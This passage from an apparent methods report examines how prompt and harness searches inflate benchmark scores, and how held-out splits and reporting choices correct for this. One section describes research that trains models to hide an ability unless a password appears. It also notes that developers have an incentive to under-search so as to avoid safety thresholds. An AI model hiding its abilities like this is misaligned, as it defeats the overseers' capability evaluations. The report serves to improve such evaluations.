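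Automatic searches can write such rules in bulk. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, describe an optimizer called AHE. They started it from a harness with a single tool, a command line, and ran it on Terminal-Bench 2, whose 89 tasks include building old software and recovering a damaged database. Each round has four steps:

1. The agent attempts every task at least twice.
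2. A second agent reads the transcripts and the test results, and writes a report on why each task succeeded or failed.
3. A third agent edits the harness and lists the tasks that it expects each edit to fix or break.
4. The next round's results show whether the edits worked, and the program reverts those that didn't.

After the last round, AHE returns the version with the highest test score. The same test results also show the editing agent which tasks failed and why. Hu and Tang's experiments on repeated rounds didn't cover this kind of feedback.

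AHE's tool code grew to 1,364 lines, far too many for the earlier bound based on prompt length to guarantee anything with 89 tasks.

With so few tasks, each one is worth 1.1 points, and the same harness can solve a task in one run and fail it in the next. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured one unchanged harness with GPT-5.4 mini twice and got 59.4% and 56.9%, although each figure was an average of two runs. Across three models, one attempt solved 67.6% of the tasks, and five attempts solved 82.0% at least once. These last two figures imply that two runs of the same harness disagree on between 7% and 29% of tasks. If they disagree on 15%, a single run's score has a standard deviation of 2.9 points. The best of ten equally good harnesses, each run twice on every task, would then score about 3 points above its true average.

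This kind of noise can lead a search to keep useless edits. In Shawn's experiment, greedy acceptance kept many changes when the agent's replies were random, but 72% to 100% of those changes counted as false improvements in an audit without random sampling.

### Better harness or more attempts?

A harness can score higher because the search fitted it to the tasks in the benchmark. An evaluator can check for this by freezing the harness and comparing it with the starting version on tasks the search never used. If the gain came from facts about particular tasks, it should disappear on the new tasks.

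A search also attempts every task many times, which raises the number of tasks solved even if the harness never improves. Giving the starting harness the same number of attempts and the same test feedback isolates this effect. Kapoor and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2024 on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. They called a model up to five times, with slightly more randomness each time, until its code passed the example tests. This loop was about as accurate as the best of the elaborate agents they tested, one of which cost over 50 times as much.

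A held-out test can show that a harness is better, but not that the search was the best use of the computing budget. A comparison with matched attempts addresses the budget question and can show that retrying solves more benchmark tasks, but it doesn't show how the new harness would do on other tasks.

### Five attempts per task on Terminal-Bench

Wang and colleagues made both comparisons. They used Terminal-Bench 2.1, which repairs 28 of the 89 tasks, with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. Every method started from AHE's one-tool harness and had a budget of five attempts per task:

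- Parallel sampling makes five independent attempts with the starting harness and then picks one.
- Sequential refinement also keeps the starting harness, but each new attempt builds on a summary of the one before.
- Harness evolution uses AHE to revise one harness for all the tasks over five rounds.
- Harness scaling revises the harness separately for each task after every attempt.

The table shows percentages averaged over the three models. Pass@1 is meant to be the success rate of a single attempt, and pass@5 is the share of tasks that at least one of five attempts solves.

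| Method | Without unit tests, pass@1 | With unit tests, pass@1 | With unit tests, pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness, one attempt | 68.2 | 67.6 | – |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3 | 76.9 | 87.1 |
| Harness evolution | 67.4 | 69.7 | 79.0 |
| Harness scaling | 71.8 | 75.5 | 85.6 |

Without unit tests, the model has to evaluate its own work. In parallel sampling, it chooses among its five answers, which raised the score for all three models. Harness evolution scored slightly lower than the starting harness on average, and it lowered GPT-5.4's score from 75.3% to 69.7%.

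With unit tests, harness evolution's pass@5 was 79.0 and parallel sampling's was 82.0, a difference of less than three tasks. Most of this gap comes from GPT-5.4 mini, where harness evolution was 9.5 points behind. It was 1.6 points behind with Opus 4.6 and 2.2 points ahead with GPT-5.4. Comparing the pass@1 scores, 69.7 for harness evolution and 82.0 for parallel sampling, is misleading. Harness evolution's pass@1 is the success rate of a single attempt, while parallel sampling's equals its pass@5 because the tests had already picked a successful attempt out of five wherever there was one.

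Sequential refinement provides stronger evidence for retrying. With the same number of attempts and the same tests as harness evolution, it had a higher pass@5 with all three models, by 8 points on average. If the aim is to solve these 89 tasks and the tests are available, the results support revising the answer rather than a shared harness.

Doubling the number of attempts to ten with Opus 4.6 made little difference. With unit tests, harness evolution solved 86.5% of the tasks at least once, compared with 88.7% for parallel sampling and 93.1% for sequential refinement. Harness scaling reached 94.4%, but Wang and colleagues consider its lead within the variation between runs.

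### The same search on unseen tasks

Matching the number of attempts can be unfair to a reusable harness, because the search for it happens once, while parallel sampling needs four extra attempts on every new task. A search that makes five attempts at each of 45 tasks uses 225 runs, about as many as the extra attempts parallel sampling would need for 56 new tasks. After that, the new harness would be the better choice because it needs fewer runs, provided that it also worked better on new tasks.

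To check this, Wang and colleagues split the benchmark into 45 tasks for the search, 10 for choosing among the resulting harnesses and 34 for the final test. These are the success rates on the 34 test tasks:

| Model | Starting harness | Evolved harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.3% | 64.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 72.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4% | 53.0% |
| Average | 63.2% | 63.2% |

Each change amounts to less than one task out of 34. With ten rounds instead of five, the evolved harness for Opus 4.6 scored 63.0%, again almost the same as the starting version's score.

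Wang and colleagues interpret this as severe overfitting and contrast it with the gains on the tasks used in the search. But pass@1 on those tasks rose by only 2.1 points on average, so there was little gain that could fail to transfer. The results are at least as consistent with a search that barely improved the harness as with one that found large gains specific to its tasks.

The test is also too small to rule out a moderate benefit. If two runs disagree on 15% of tasks, the average change over the three models has a standard error of about 2.7 points from run-to-run noise alone, so the test could easily have missed a true gain of 5 points. The choice among harnesses used only 10 tasks, so one lucky success could raise a version's score by 10 points in a single run. The selection might therefore have missed a better harness among the candidates.

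The edits themselves show some fitting. With harness scaling, the revised prompts named the exact version of a program to install and stored facts about a particular dataset. Such notes save time when the agent sees the same task again but are of little use elsewhere. This isn't a fault in the method, because harness scaling is supposed to adapt to one task, but it means the benchmark score isn't evidence that the harness can be reused on other tasks.

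### How the developers defend their splits

Wang and colleagues tested a reduced version of AHE. They mostly ran five rounds with one attempt per task, while Lin and colleagues ran ten rounds with at least two. Wang and colleagues also switched off AHE's "explore agent", saying that it imports harnesses already tuned for the benchmark. Lin and colleagues describe it as collecting a few reusable skills from the framework's source code and public references on coding agents. Wang and colleagues' ten-round run partly addresses the difference in rounds, but the effects of using fewer attempts and switching off the explore agent remain unknown.

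In Lin and colleagues' own experiment, a single search with GPT-5.4 raised the average score across all 89 tasks from 69.7% to 77.0%. This gain equals 6.5 tasks, which is not a whole number because each score averages repeated attempts. With the noise assumed above, choosing the best of ten versions could account for about 3 of the 7.3 percentage points.

They also ran the finished harness with other models. It gained 10.1 points with a DeepSeek model, 6.3 with a Qwen model and 5.1 with a Gemini model, so luck in the GPT-5.4 runs probably doesn't explain the whole gain. But these tests used the same 89 tasks, so they can't show whether the harness is overfitted to them. For example, a lesson in its memory about canceling queued jobs resembles one of the benchmark's tasks and would help any model attempting that task.

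Their other transfer test used new tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the 500 software engineering tasks described earlier, the evolved harness scored 75.6% and the starting one 75.2%, a difference of two tasks. The evolved harness used 12% fewer tokens, so the results better support a gain in efficiency than in accuracy. SWE-bench is a hard test of transfer, though, and a harness could do better on other command-line tasks without improving much on this benchmark.

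*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) gives a more direct reply. Its optimizer gives a coding agent the code, scores and transcripts of every earlier candidate. On Terminal-Bench 2, Lee and colleagues ran the search and reported results on the same 89 tasks. They disclose this and call the benchmark a "discovery problem", where the goal is to find a harness that does well on these particular tasks. They argue that other teams also tune on this benchmark, and that a separate split would leave too few tasks to guide the search. They also checked the evolved harnesses by hand and with an automated search for strings copied from specific tasks.

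This is a reasonable defense of the search, and the split used by Wang and colleagues shows how few tasks are left for tuning and testing when a benchmark of 89 is divided. But the final score still isn't an estimate of performance on new tasks. Checking for copied strings can't detect a rule that looks general but happens to suit these tasks, and it can't correct for lucky runs. With Opus 4.6, the new harness scored 76.4% and the human-designed harness it built on scored 74.7%, a difference of one or two tasks.

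The main change behind that score looks useful beyond the benchmark. Before the agent starts, the harness lists the working folder, the installed programming languages and the available memory, which saves the agent several steps. The search log contains a reference to a lesson from a separate, earlier search, so the number of candidates in the final run understates how much searching shaped the result.

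Lee and colleagues kept held-out data in their other two experiments. For text classification, the chosen harness scored 48.6% on test items from three datasets, compared with 40.9% for the best earlier method. On nine datasets the search had not used, it averaged 73.1%, compared with 70.2%. But their claim to beat other automatic optimizers by more than 10 points is based on the selection set, where the best candidate scored 56.7%.

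For olympiad mathematics, they tried 109 ways of retrieving solved examples on 250 problems, and then tested one on 200 new problems. Models scored 4.7 points higher on average with it than without retrieval, and 1.3 points higher than with a standard retrieval method. The paper describes five models as held out, although one of them was used to choose the harness. Excluding that model raises the average gain over no retrieval slightly, to about 5.1 points. Harness searches can therefore find improvements that carry over to new items, and the null result on Terminal-Bench can't be assumed to hold for other tasks.

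### Adapting to a single game

Wang and colleagues suspected that Terminal-Bench leaves little room for a harness to raise scores, because a command line and a short prompt are enough for most of the tasks a model can solve. But in the leaderboard scores that Lee and colleagues reprint, harnesses using Opus 4.6 ranged from 58.0% to 81.8%, which complicates this explanation. A poor harness can evidently lower a model's score, but some of the top harnesses were also tuned on the benchmark.

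They then turned to games, which are harder and give feedback throughout. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. They now started from VISTA, a strong harness for such games, with its memory switched off. Harness scaling let the agent write itself notes, skills and tools during a game, while sequential refinement kept the harness fixed. Both methods had 2,000 actions per game.

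On the 25 public games, the average score rose from 43.3 to 77.5 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 21.1 to 38.2 with GPT-5.6 Terra. The study reports these as gains of about 80% relative to the baseline score. The scoring rule magnifies improvements in efficiency because it squares the ratio of human to agent actions, so an agent that needs twice as many actions as a person gets a quarter of the credit for a level. The average number of levels completed per game rose by less than 40% with both models, from 4.5 to 6.2 with Opus and from 3.5 to 4.8 with Terra.

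In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra kept misreading small symbols on the screen. With memory alone, it completed one of six levels in 1,415 actions. When it could also write tools, it made one that compared the symbols pixel by pixel and finished all six levels in 256 actions.

The 11% gain on EdgeBench is weaker evidence. Across five simulation games, each with a 12-hour limit, the gain averaged 13.3% for Opus 4.8 and 8.5% for GPT-5.4. Harness scaling scored higher in seven of the ten comparisons. Most of the gain with GPT-5.4 came from a theme-park game.

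These results support the claim that an agent allowed to rewrite its own harness gets further in an unfamiliar game than one allowed only to revise its strategy. Reusing the same task isn't a flaw here, because learning the game is part of the test and uses up the budget. Each game is a fresh trial of the method, and an agent often reaches later levels with tools it wrote for earlier ones. But the study didn't test a harness evolved on some games, then frozen, on other games, so the gains don't show that the search produces a better harness for games in general. The budgets also matched only in actions or hours. In ARC-AGI-3, writing and running tools didn't count toward the budget, and the agents did this about 140 to 220 times per game.

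### Agents that learn from a stream of tasks

Some agents change their memory after every task, without a separate search. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) retested two such methods, Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank, on three benchmarks of web browser tasks. The agent attempts a task, learns whether it succeeded and writes down lessons for later tasks. Because it attempts each task before seeing that task's result, reusing test items doesn't directly inflate the score.

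Under these conditions, ReasoningBank raised the average WebArena success rate over three runs by only 1.5 points (p = 0.23), and Agent Workflow Memory lowered it by 0.7. Task order mattered more. The default order runs roughly from easy to hard, and when Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks, ReasoningBank scored 4.5 points lower than an agent without memory.

One reason may be in the agents' notes, many of which included advice to use programming interfaces that weren't available in the browser. When a map site failed to load, one agent estimated the distance with a formula for points on a sphere. The estimate was sometimes close enough to pass, so the agent stored the method and reused it. Giving the memory system the scoring rules, error messages and clearer instructions recovered only 31% of the loss from shuffling.

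Memory also seemed to make results less repeatable. The standard deviation across runs rose in 17 of 24 comparisons, although three runs give only a rough estimate of it. On WebArena's 180 GitLab tasks, the best and worst runs differed by 4.4 points without memory and 7.8 with ReasoningBank. With that much variation, a developer who runs the agent three times and publishes the best run can expect to overstate its average success rate by almost 3 points.

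### What to hold out

An evaluator should choose which tasks to hold out based on how general the agent is claimed to be. Kapoor and colleagues distinguished four levels of generality and checked whether 17 agent benchmarks had or planned a suitable held-out set.

| What the agent should handle | What to hold out | Benchmarks with a suitable set |
|---|---|---|
| One task, with the same kind of data | New items from the same source | 1 of 1 |
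| One task under changing conditions | Items from different conditions | 3 of 6 |
| Any task in one domain | Whole tasks | 1 of 8 |
| Tasks in many domains | Whole domains | 0 of 2 |

Seven of the benchmarks had no held-out set and no stated plan for one. The counts date from 2024, but the distinction also applies to harness evolution. The 34 test tasks in the study by Wang and colleagues can support a claim about command-line work, while running AHE's harness with new models holds out no tasks. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) is better designed to support a broader claim because it tests its evolved agents on four benchmarks other than the one used to select them.

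Even for a single kind of task, a change in conditions can reverse a gain. In *When Non-Adversarial Noise Hurts Learning* (2026), an agent for spreadsheet tasks improved from 79.6% to 90.0% after building up a store of skills. Under one type of added noise, the same skills lowered its score from 83.8% to 77.5%. The size of this reversal is uncertain, since the agent without skills scored higher with the noise than without it, which suggests that the measurements vary by several points. Skills learned under the same noise brought the score down to 71.3%.

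## Which number a report should give

A developer who has tuned a prompt or harness can truthfully report several scores for it, and the right one depends on what the reader wants to know. A company deciding whether to release a system needs a different number from someone typing a single request into a chat window.

### Five quantities in one example

Suppose the prompts a sensible person might write for a task have an average true accuracy of 64%, with a standard deviation of 3 points. A developer writes 20 of them, scores them all on the same 100 items and keeps the best, which gets 73 right. On several thousand new items, this prompt gets 67% right.

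Other developers who ran the same kind of search with different prompts and items would get different results. If two equally good prompts disagree on 10% of items, as in the earlier tables, Hu and Tang's formula implies that such a search returns a prompt whose true accuracy averages 68.5%. Suppose also that some prompt nobody has thought of would reach 80%.

| Quantity | Value here | Question it answers |
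|---|---|---|
| Winner's score on the selection set | 73% | Which of these 20 prompts looks best? |
| Winner's accuracy on fresh data | 67% | Is this prompt good enough to deploy? |
| Average fresh-data accuracy of the tune-then-deploy procedure | 68.5% | How good is the optimizer, and how do models compare once someone has tuned each of them? |
| Accuracy of a typical untuned prompt | 64% | What does an ordinary user get? |
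| Best accuracy any prompt could reach | 80% (unknown in practice) | What is the model capable of? |

The procedure's average accuracy is the least familiar of these. Zhang and colleagues define it for a search with budget $B$ as

$$\theta(B)=\mathbb E\big[A(\hat p_B(D))\big],$$

where $D$ is the data the search uses and $\hat p_B(D)$ is the prompt it returns. The average covers different draws of the data and the search's own random choices. They contrast two questions that a reader might have after a search. One is which candidate happened to look best on one sample, and the other is what to expect from running the same rule again and using whatever it returns. If nobody searches, the prompt is fixed in advance and the questions have the same answer. (Their own estimation method, SIREN, targets a related quantity that treats the finished search as fixed.)

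A developer who has already chosen a prompt should report its accuracy on fresh data, 67%, because users will get that prompt and not an average one. But 67% is a poor measure of the optimizer because it comes from a single run. Held-out gains in the three GEPA runs on the deep-research agent ranged from 0.079 to 0.130, so a reader who saw only one run could easily have misjudged the method.

No finite search can measure the best accuracy that any prompt could reach. If a prompt scores 67% on a large fresh sample, the best possible accuracy is at least about 67%, but no number of failed attempts to find a better prompt can rule out 80%.

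### Is inflation harmless in tests of dangerous abilities?

Some evaluations test whether a model could help with something dangerous, such as a cyberattack. *Declare and Justify* (2024) describes how AI developers' safety plans use these evaluations. The developer identifies abilities that would appear before the dangerous ones and designs tasks that stand in for these earlier abilities. If a model shows the earlier abilities, the developer stops development or deployment until sufficient precautions are in place.

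An evaluator might argue that the winner's curse does no harm in such a test:

1. Missing a dangerous ability is worse than raising a false alarm, so the evaluator wants an upper bound on what the model can do.
2. The best score from a search over prompts is too high on average.
3. The error is therefore on the safe side, and the evaluator doesn't need to correct it.

The argument applies only when a high score indicates danger. If a developer instead searches for the system prompt with the highest refusal rate on harmful requests, an inflated rate makes the model look safer than it is.

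Even in a test of dangerous abilities, the best score isn't necessarily an upper bound. It overestimates the winning prompt's accuracy, but an upper bound has to be at least as high as the accuracy of every possible prompt. In the example, the best score of 73% is above the winning prompt's accuracy of 67% but below the 80% that another prompt could reach.

The inflated score may be higher than any prompt can reach. In the earlier example of 50 prompts with a true accuracy of 70%, the best one appeared to reach about 77% on 200 items. The inflated score could still be defended as an upper bound, since an upper bound doesn't have to be attainable and an attacker may find a better prompt than the evaluator did. That is a good reason to add a safety margin, but the margin's size shouldn't depend on how much luck inflated the score. With 20,000 items instead of 200, the margin would shrink from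 about 7 points to 0.7, although the attacker's chance of finding a better prompt would be the same. An evaluator who wants a margin can add one openly and explain its size.

Inflation also grows with the number of prompts tried, which distorts comparisons between models and against thresholds. Suppose two models each have a true accuracy of 68% under every prompt, and a score of 72% triggers precautions. With 100 items and the same disagreement rate as before, the best of two prompts scores about 69.3% on average, while the best of 100 scores about 73.6%. On these averages, only the model tested with 100 prompts looks dangerous enough to need precautions, so a developer who wants to avoid them has a reason to try fewer prompts.

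Requiring everyone to use the same number of prompts and items, with a threshold set by the same procedure, would remove the incentive and much of the distortion. But inflation also depends on how often a model's answers change with the prompt's wording. Across the range of noise implied by Hu and Tang's measurements, the best of 100 equally good prompts on 100 items would score between 2.5 and 8.7 points too high. Identical searches could therefore inflate the scores of two equally capable models by quite different amounts. Scoring the chosen prompts on fresh items removes this inflation for both models.

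The most serious problem is that a narrow prompt search can underestimate a model's full ability by far more than the few points that luck adds. *The Elicitation Game* notes that people have drawn previously hidden abilities out of models in numerous cases, sometimes long after release. To study this, it trains models to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. A search over 100 ordinary prompts would probably miss such an ability completely. *When does capability elicitation bound risk*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that further training on human demonstrations could also miss a model's full ability, because the model might do better with inhuman strategies than by imitating the demonstrations.

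A tuned score can therefore be too low as a bound and too high as an estimate at the same time, as 73% is here. Every practical score falls short of the ceiling, and the best argument for reporting an inflated one is that it is closer, here by 6 points. But those points come from luck and would be the same whether the ceiling was 74% or 95%, so they don't help the evaluator locate it. A wider search with better methods does help, because any gain that holds on fresh items is something the model can really do.

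The argument does work for a quick check. If the best of many prompts scores 40% and the threshold is 70%, correcting for selection would normally lower the score further, so the evaluator can be fairly confident that none of those prompts reaches the threshold. An untried prompt still might.

### What evaluators advise

Elicitation means trying to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools or further training. In its example guidelines, METR (2024), an organization that evaluates what AI models can do, aims for a score that represents the abilities someone could plausibly reach with moderate elicitation. It tells evaluators to improve the agent on a development set and then score it on a separate test set. An evaluator can therefore tune the agent extensively and still report a score from items that were not used for tuning.

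The guidelines divide an agent's failures into three kinds:

- Spurious failures have a simple fix that works on almost any task, such as a bug that cuts off the instructions or a refusal that a little training would remove.
- Real failures have no obvious fix, such as wrong reasoning about a difficult technical concept.
- Tradeoffs have a fix that helps on some tasks but may hurt on others, such as checking every step so carefully that the agent runs out of tokens.

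Evaluators try to fix real failures, spurious failures and tradeoffs on the development set. On the test set, they leave real failures as they are, but for spurious ones they may either fix the problem and rerun the task or count the run as a success. They can treat tradeoffs as either real or spurious failures.

This protects against underestimating a model that fails for a trivial reason, but it can also raise the score by chance. Suppose an agent succeeds on half of its attempts by chance, and the evaluators mistake one failure in five for a spurious one and rerun the task. The expected score rises from 50% to 55%, because only failures get a second try. METR suggests that a third party read the transcripts, but the review it describes covers runs counted as failures. Checking the tasks that succeeded on a rerun would catch real failures that were mistaken for spurious ones.

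The guidelines also say to use the highest-performing version of an agent. Evaluators who choose that version by its test score bring back the winner's curse, which they can avoid by choosing it on the development set.

METR warns that a much higher score on the development set than on the test set may mean that the evaluators have overfitted the agent to the development tasks, especially if it fails in different ways on the test set. Ideally, METR says, they should then also test a less closely fitted agent to see whether the tuning has lowered the test score. At the end, evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve performance dramatically and that any safety margin they used is sufficient. METR recommends that another team then try to beat the result. It described all of this as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only" and had not yet run a full evaluation this way.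 In a separate study of how much its own elicitation work had helped, METR used new tasks to avoid overfitting to the ones that had guided the work.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also gives priority to not underestimating what models can do. Its *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* calls for testing models at the upper limit of their abilities, and cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as increasing training compute five- to twentyfold would. The checklist includes setting a suitable baseline, running a pilot study, preventing data leakage and accounting for differences between training and test data. Researchers also report negative results to colleagues, which should make abandoned attempts easier to count.

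AISI also uses elicitation to estimate what attackers with different levels of skill, knowledge and computing resources could achieve. The average accuracy of a tune-then-deploy procedure suits this purpose well because it is reported for a stated budget. An evaluator could report one figure for someone who tries a single prompt and another for a group that has the resources for a long search.

### Reporting a spread over prompts

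An evaluator who wants to know what performance ordinary users get can score many reasonable prompts instead of picking the best one. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) collected about 5,000 paraphrases of benchmark instructions, most of them written by a language model and checked by hand. In their main test, they ran up to 16 models on 25 tasks, with 100 items per prompt. On 15 of the tasks, they found two paraphrases that produced mostly opposite rankings of the models.

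Small prompt edits sometimes had opposite effects on closely related models. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" in a request for a word without a given letter raised one model's accuracy from 19% to 81%. The same edit lowered the accuracy of a smaller model in the same family from 54% to 12%. A benchmark with a single prompt would have ranked the two models in opposite orders depending on which verb it used.

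Mizrahi and colleagues propose three summaries for different readers. The maximum over prompts is for developers who will build one fixed prompt into a product, and the average is for model developers who want to show that a model works with many wordings. The third is a combined score for choosing a model to serve many applications:

$$\text{combined}=\text{max}\times\big(1-(\text{max}-\text{average})\big).$$

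On a rhyming task, for example, the model Falcon scored 0.74 with its best prompt but averaged 0.17 across prompts, so its combined score is 0.74 × 0.43, or about 0.32. The maximum is measured on the same data used to choose the prompt, and Mizrahi and colleagues advise developers to check the chosen prompt on a new sample. The average doesn't need this check because it doesn't involve choosing a prompt.

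Running hundreds of prompts on every item is expensive. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, introduced PromptEval, which estimates the whole distribution of scores from a small share of the runs:

1. Choose pairs of prompts and items at random, so that each prompt and each item appears about equally often, and run the model on those pairs.
2. Fit a model in which the chance of a right answer depends on the prompt's quality $q_i$ and the item's difficulty $d_j$. In its simplest form, this chance is $1/(1+e^{-(q_i-d_j)})$.
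3. Use the fitted model to fill in the missing results, then compute each prompt's average score.
4. Report the median, the 5% quantile and the 95% quantile of those averages.

Maia Polo and colleagues interpret the median as typical performance, the 95% quantile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5% quantile as the low end for a user who knows little about prompting. On MMLU, a set of about 14,000 exam questions in 57 subjects, their method, PromptEval, estimated the quantiles for 100 prompt templates with about as many runs as it takes to test two templates in full. Estimating the median took fewer runs than estimating the extreme quantiles.

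They also ran all 100 templates on MMLU with 15 open models. Averaged over all subjects, the template made little difference, and the same model came first every time. Within single subjects, the best and worst templates typically differed by around 10 points. Luck could explain much of that gap. A subject has about 246 questions on average, and if any two of 100 equally good templates disagreed on 10% of the questions, the best and worst would differ by about 7 points.

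Noise also pushes the high and low quantiles outward, because it spreads the scores more widely than the true accuracies. In the example at the start of this section, the true 95% quantile is 68.9%, but the 95% quantile of the scores on 100 items would be about 70.2%. The median stays at 64%. PromptEval reduces the number of runs, but it can't remove this error because it estimates scores on the benchmark's own items.

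A spread also depends on which prompts the evaluator includes, and Maia Polo and colleagues leave open how to choose them. Machine-written paraphrases of a benchmark's instruction may be more or less careful than what real users type. A claim about ordinary users would be more convincing if it were based on a sample of prompts they wrote.

### Giving every model the same prompt or the same tuning

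A typical prompt is a good basis for comparing models that people will use without tuning. A company that plans to tune whichever model it buys needs a different comparison, because one shared prompt may suit some models better than others. *DSPy* (2023), which introduced the software framework, proposes comparing models on a task "with program P when compiled with strategy S", so every model gets the same pipeline and tuning method but not necessarily the same final prompt.

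*Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the choice of prompt changes a leaderboard. It tested six models with five prompting methods on seven benchmarks from HELM, an evaluation framework that normally gives every model the same prompt. With each model's best method, accuracy was about 6 points higher on average than with HELM's prompt, and the ranking changed on five of the seven benchmarks.

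The optimizers never saw the test items, but Aali and colleagues chose the best of the five methods by test score. For equally good methods on 1,000 items, this would inflate the result by about 0.8 points, which is too little to explain the average gain. It could decide a close ranking, though, so it helps to look at the individual cases:

- On the mathematics problems in GSM8K, GPT-4o went from 2.9 points behind Gemini 2.0 Flash to 6.5 points ahead. The new lead is too large to be due to this selection.
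- On MMLU-Pro, o3 Mini led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 0.8 points with HELM's prompt and trailed by 2.2 with the best methods. Claude was also ahead under each of the three methods that asked for written reasoning, by 3.5 to 4.5 points, so its lead doesn't depend on choosing the best one.
- On MedCalc-Bench, a test of medical calculations, Claude moved from 13 points behind o3 Mini to 0.6 ahead. The final order is uncertain, but the large gap clearly depended on the prompt.

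Most of the improvement came from asking for step-by-step reasoning. The average over all models and benchmarks was 60.5% with HELM's prompt, 66.2% with a short request for reasoning and 66.3% with the optimizers. A leaderboard could therefore remove much of the unfairness by adding such a request, without running a search. Aali and colleagues recommend that leaderboards report several prompts. They also warn that results like theirs could encourage gaming unless evaluators standardize the kinds of prompts, report search budgets or summarize performance over several prompts.

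*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (October 2026) shows why the tuning method matters too. Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues ran six optimizers on eight models using 559 training puzzles, then tested the resulting prompts on 559 others. Every search started from the same one-sentence instruction to find the best move. The table shows the percentage of test puzzles solved by the three models with the highest starting scores, averaged over three runs.

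| Optimizer | Can change | Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | GPT-5.6 Luna | Muse Spark 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 26.3 | 31.7 | 31.9 |
| GEPA | Both | 27.0 | 31.5 | 32.2 |
| COPRO | Instructions | 29.1 | 31.0 | kept starting prompt |
| BootstrapFewShot | Examples | 32.4 | 23.2 | 28.9 |
| BootstrapRandomSearch | Examples | 33.2 | kept starting prompt | 30.6 |
| MIPROv2 | Both | 33.0 | 30.1 | 29.9 |
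| SIMBA | Both | 33.9 | kept starting prompt | 32.7 |

Lesort and colleagues report that optimization moved Flash Lite from third place to first among these models. The gain of 7.6 points is convincing, since three other optimizers raised the model's score by at least 6. But when each model uses its best optimizer, Flash Lite leads Muse Spark by only about six puzzles. The researchers also chose those optimizers by test score, so the order of the two models remains uncertain.

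Flash Lite comes first with four of the six optimizers and last with GEPA and COPRO. Tuning every model on a leaderboard with GEPA would have left the original order unchanged, while tuning them with SIMBA would have swapped Flash Lite and Muse Spark. Both leaderboards would have tuned every model the same way, so a report comparing tuned models needs to name the optimizer.

Giving all the models the same tuned prompt would not be a fair alternative. The prompt that most helped Flash Lite lowered the accuracy of five of the seven other models. A prompt tuned for a weaker model called Jev did raise the average score of all seven others, but an evaluator would have to test whether a tuned prompt transfers to each model.

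An equal budget can mean several things, such as equal spending or an equal number of trials. With the starting prompt, 1,000 calls cost $0.17 for Flash Lite and $1.92 for Luna, so the same money buys about 11 times as many trials with Flash Lite. Lesort and colleagues ran each optimizer with its recommended settings and did not equalize computing budgets.

An evaluator can report $\theta(B)$ at several search budgets, starting with no search, and state whether $B$ counts trials, tokens or money. If two models' curves cross, the better choice depends on how much tuning the developer will do.

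## Held-out splits and statistical corrections

The simplest way to keep some items out of a prompt search is to set them aside before it begins. When labelled items are too scarce for that, repeated splits and statistical corrections can recover some of the information that held-out items would provide.

### The three-way split

Fang and colleagues recommend dividing the labelled items into three parts:

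1. **Explore (10% to 20%).** Researchers read the model's errors, rewrite the prompt and add examples as often as they like.
2. **Select (40% to 60%).** They score a fixed list of prompts and choose the best. Nobody changes a prompt after seeing these scores.
3. **Evaluate (20% to 30%).** They score the chosen prompt on items that played no part in the first two stages.

These parts correspond to the training pool, the selection set and the held-out set. An automatic optimizer breaks the rule for the selection set because it writes new prompts in response to selection scores. This makes the selection score less trustworthy but doesn't affect the held-out set.

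Developers should score both the seed prompt and the chosen prompt on the held-out set once, after the search has ended. Both need to be scored on the same items because the held-out items may be easier or harder than the selection items, which would otherwise distort the measured gain. If a developer dislikes the result and resumes tuning, the held-out set becomes a second selection set.

Before this final test, the developer should also fix the model version, sampling settings, parser and metric. If the model's replies are random, the developer can run both prompts several times and average the scores, as Fang and colleagues suggest. It's best to fix the number of runs in advance too. Developers should also publish disappointing results, because if they publish only large held-out gains, the published gains will again be too high on average.

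### How many held-out items

The size of the held-out set depends on the smallest gain $d$ that the developer wants to detect. Let $v_\Delta$ be the variance, from item to item, of the difference between the two prompts' marks. For right-or-wrong marks, this is roughly the share of items on which the prompts disagree, or twice the $v$ of the earlier tables. The number of items needed is

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,v_\Delta}{d^2}.$$

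The 1.96 comes from using a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 comes from requiring an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of size $d$.

| True gain | $v_\Delta=0.05$ | $v_\Delta=0.1$ | $v_\Delta=0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 3,920 items | 7,840 | 15,680 |
| 2 points | 980 | 1,960 | 3,920 |
| 3 points | 440 | 870 | 1,740 |
| 5 points | 160 | 310 | 630 |

Testing two prompts on the same items requires far fewer items than testing each on its own set. If both prompts have accuracies near 70%, a developer would need 870 shared items to detect a difference of 3 points, compared with about 3,700 items per prompt for separate sets.

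Fixed percentages can therefore leave the held-out set too small. With 300 labelled items, the largest share that Fang and colleagues suggest would hold out 90. If the prompts disagree on 10% of those, the measured gain has a standard error of 3.3 points, and the test will probably miss any true gain below about 9 points. It makes more sense to work out the held-out size first and divide the remaining items between exploring and selecting. A small selection set does little harm with some optimizers, such as GEPA in Hu and Tang's experiments.

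### What small splits hide

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested whether a language model can detect that a medical note leaves something out. The model reads a consultation transcript and an AI-written note, then scores the note. They paired complete notes with copies from which they had removed one fact, and measured the share of pairs in which the model scored the incomplete copy lower, counting ties as half.

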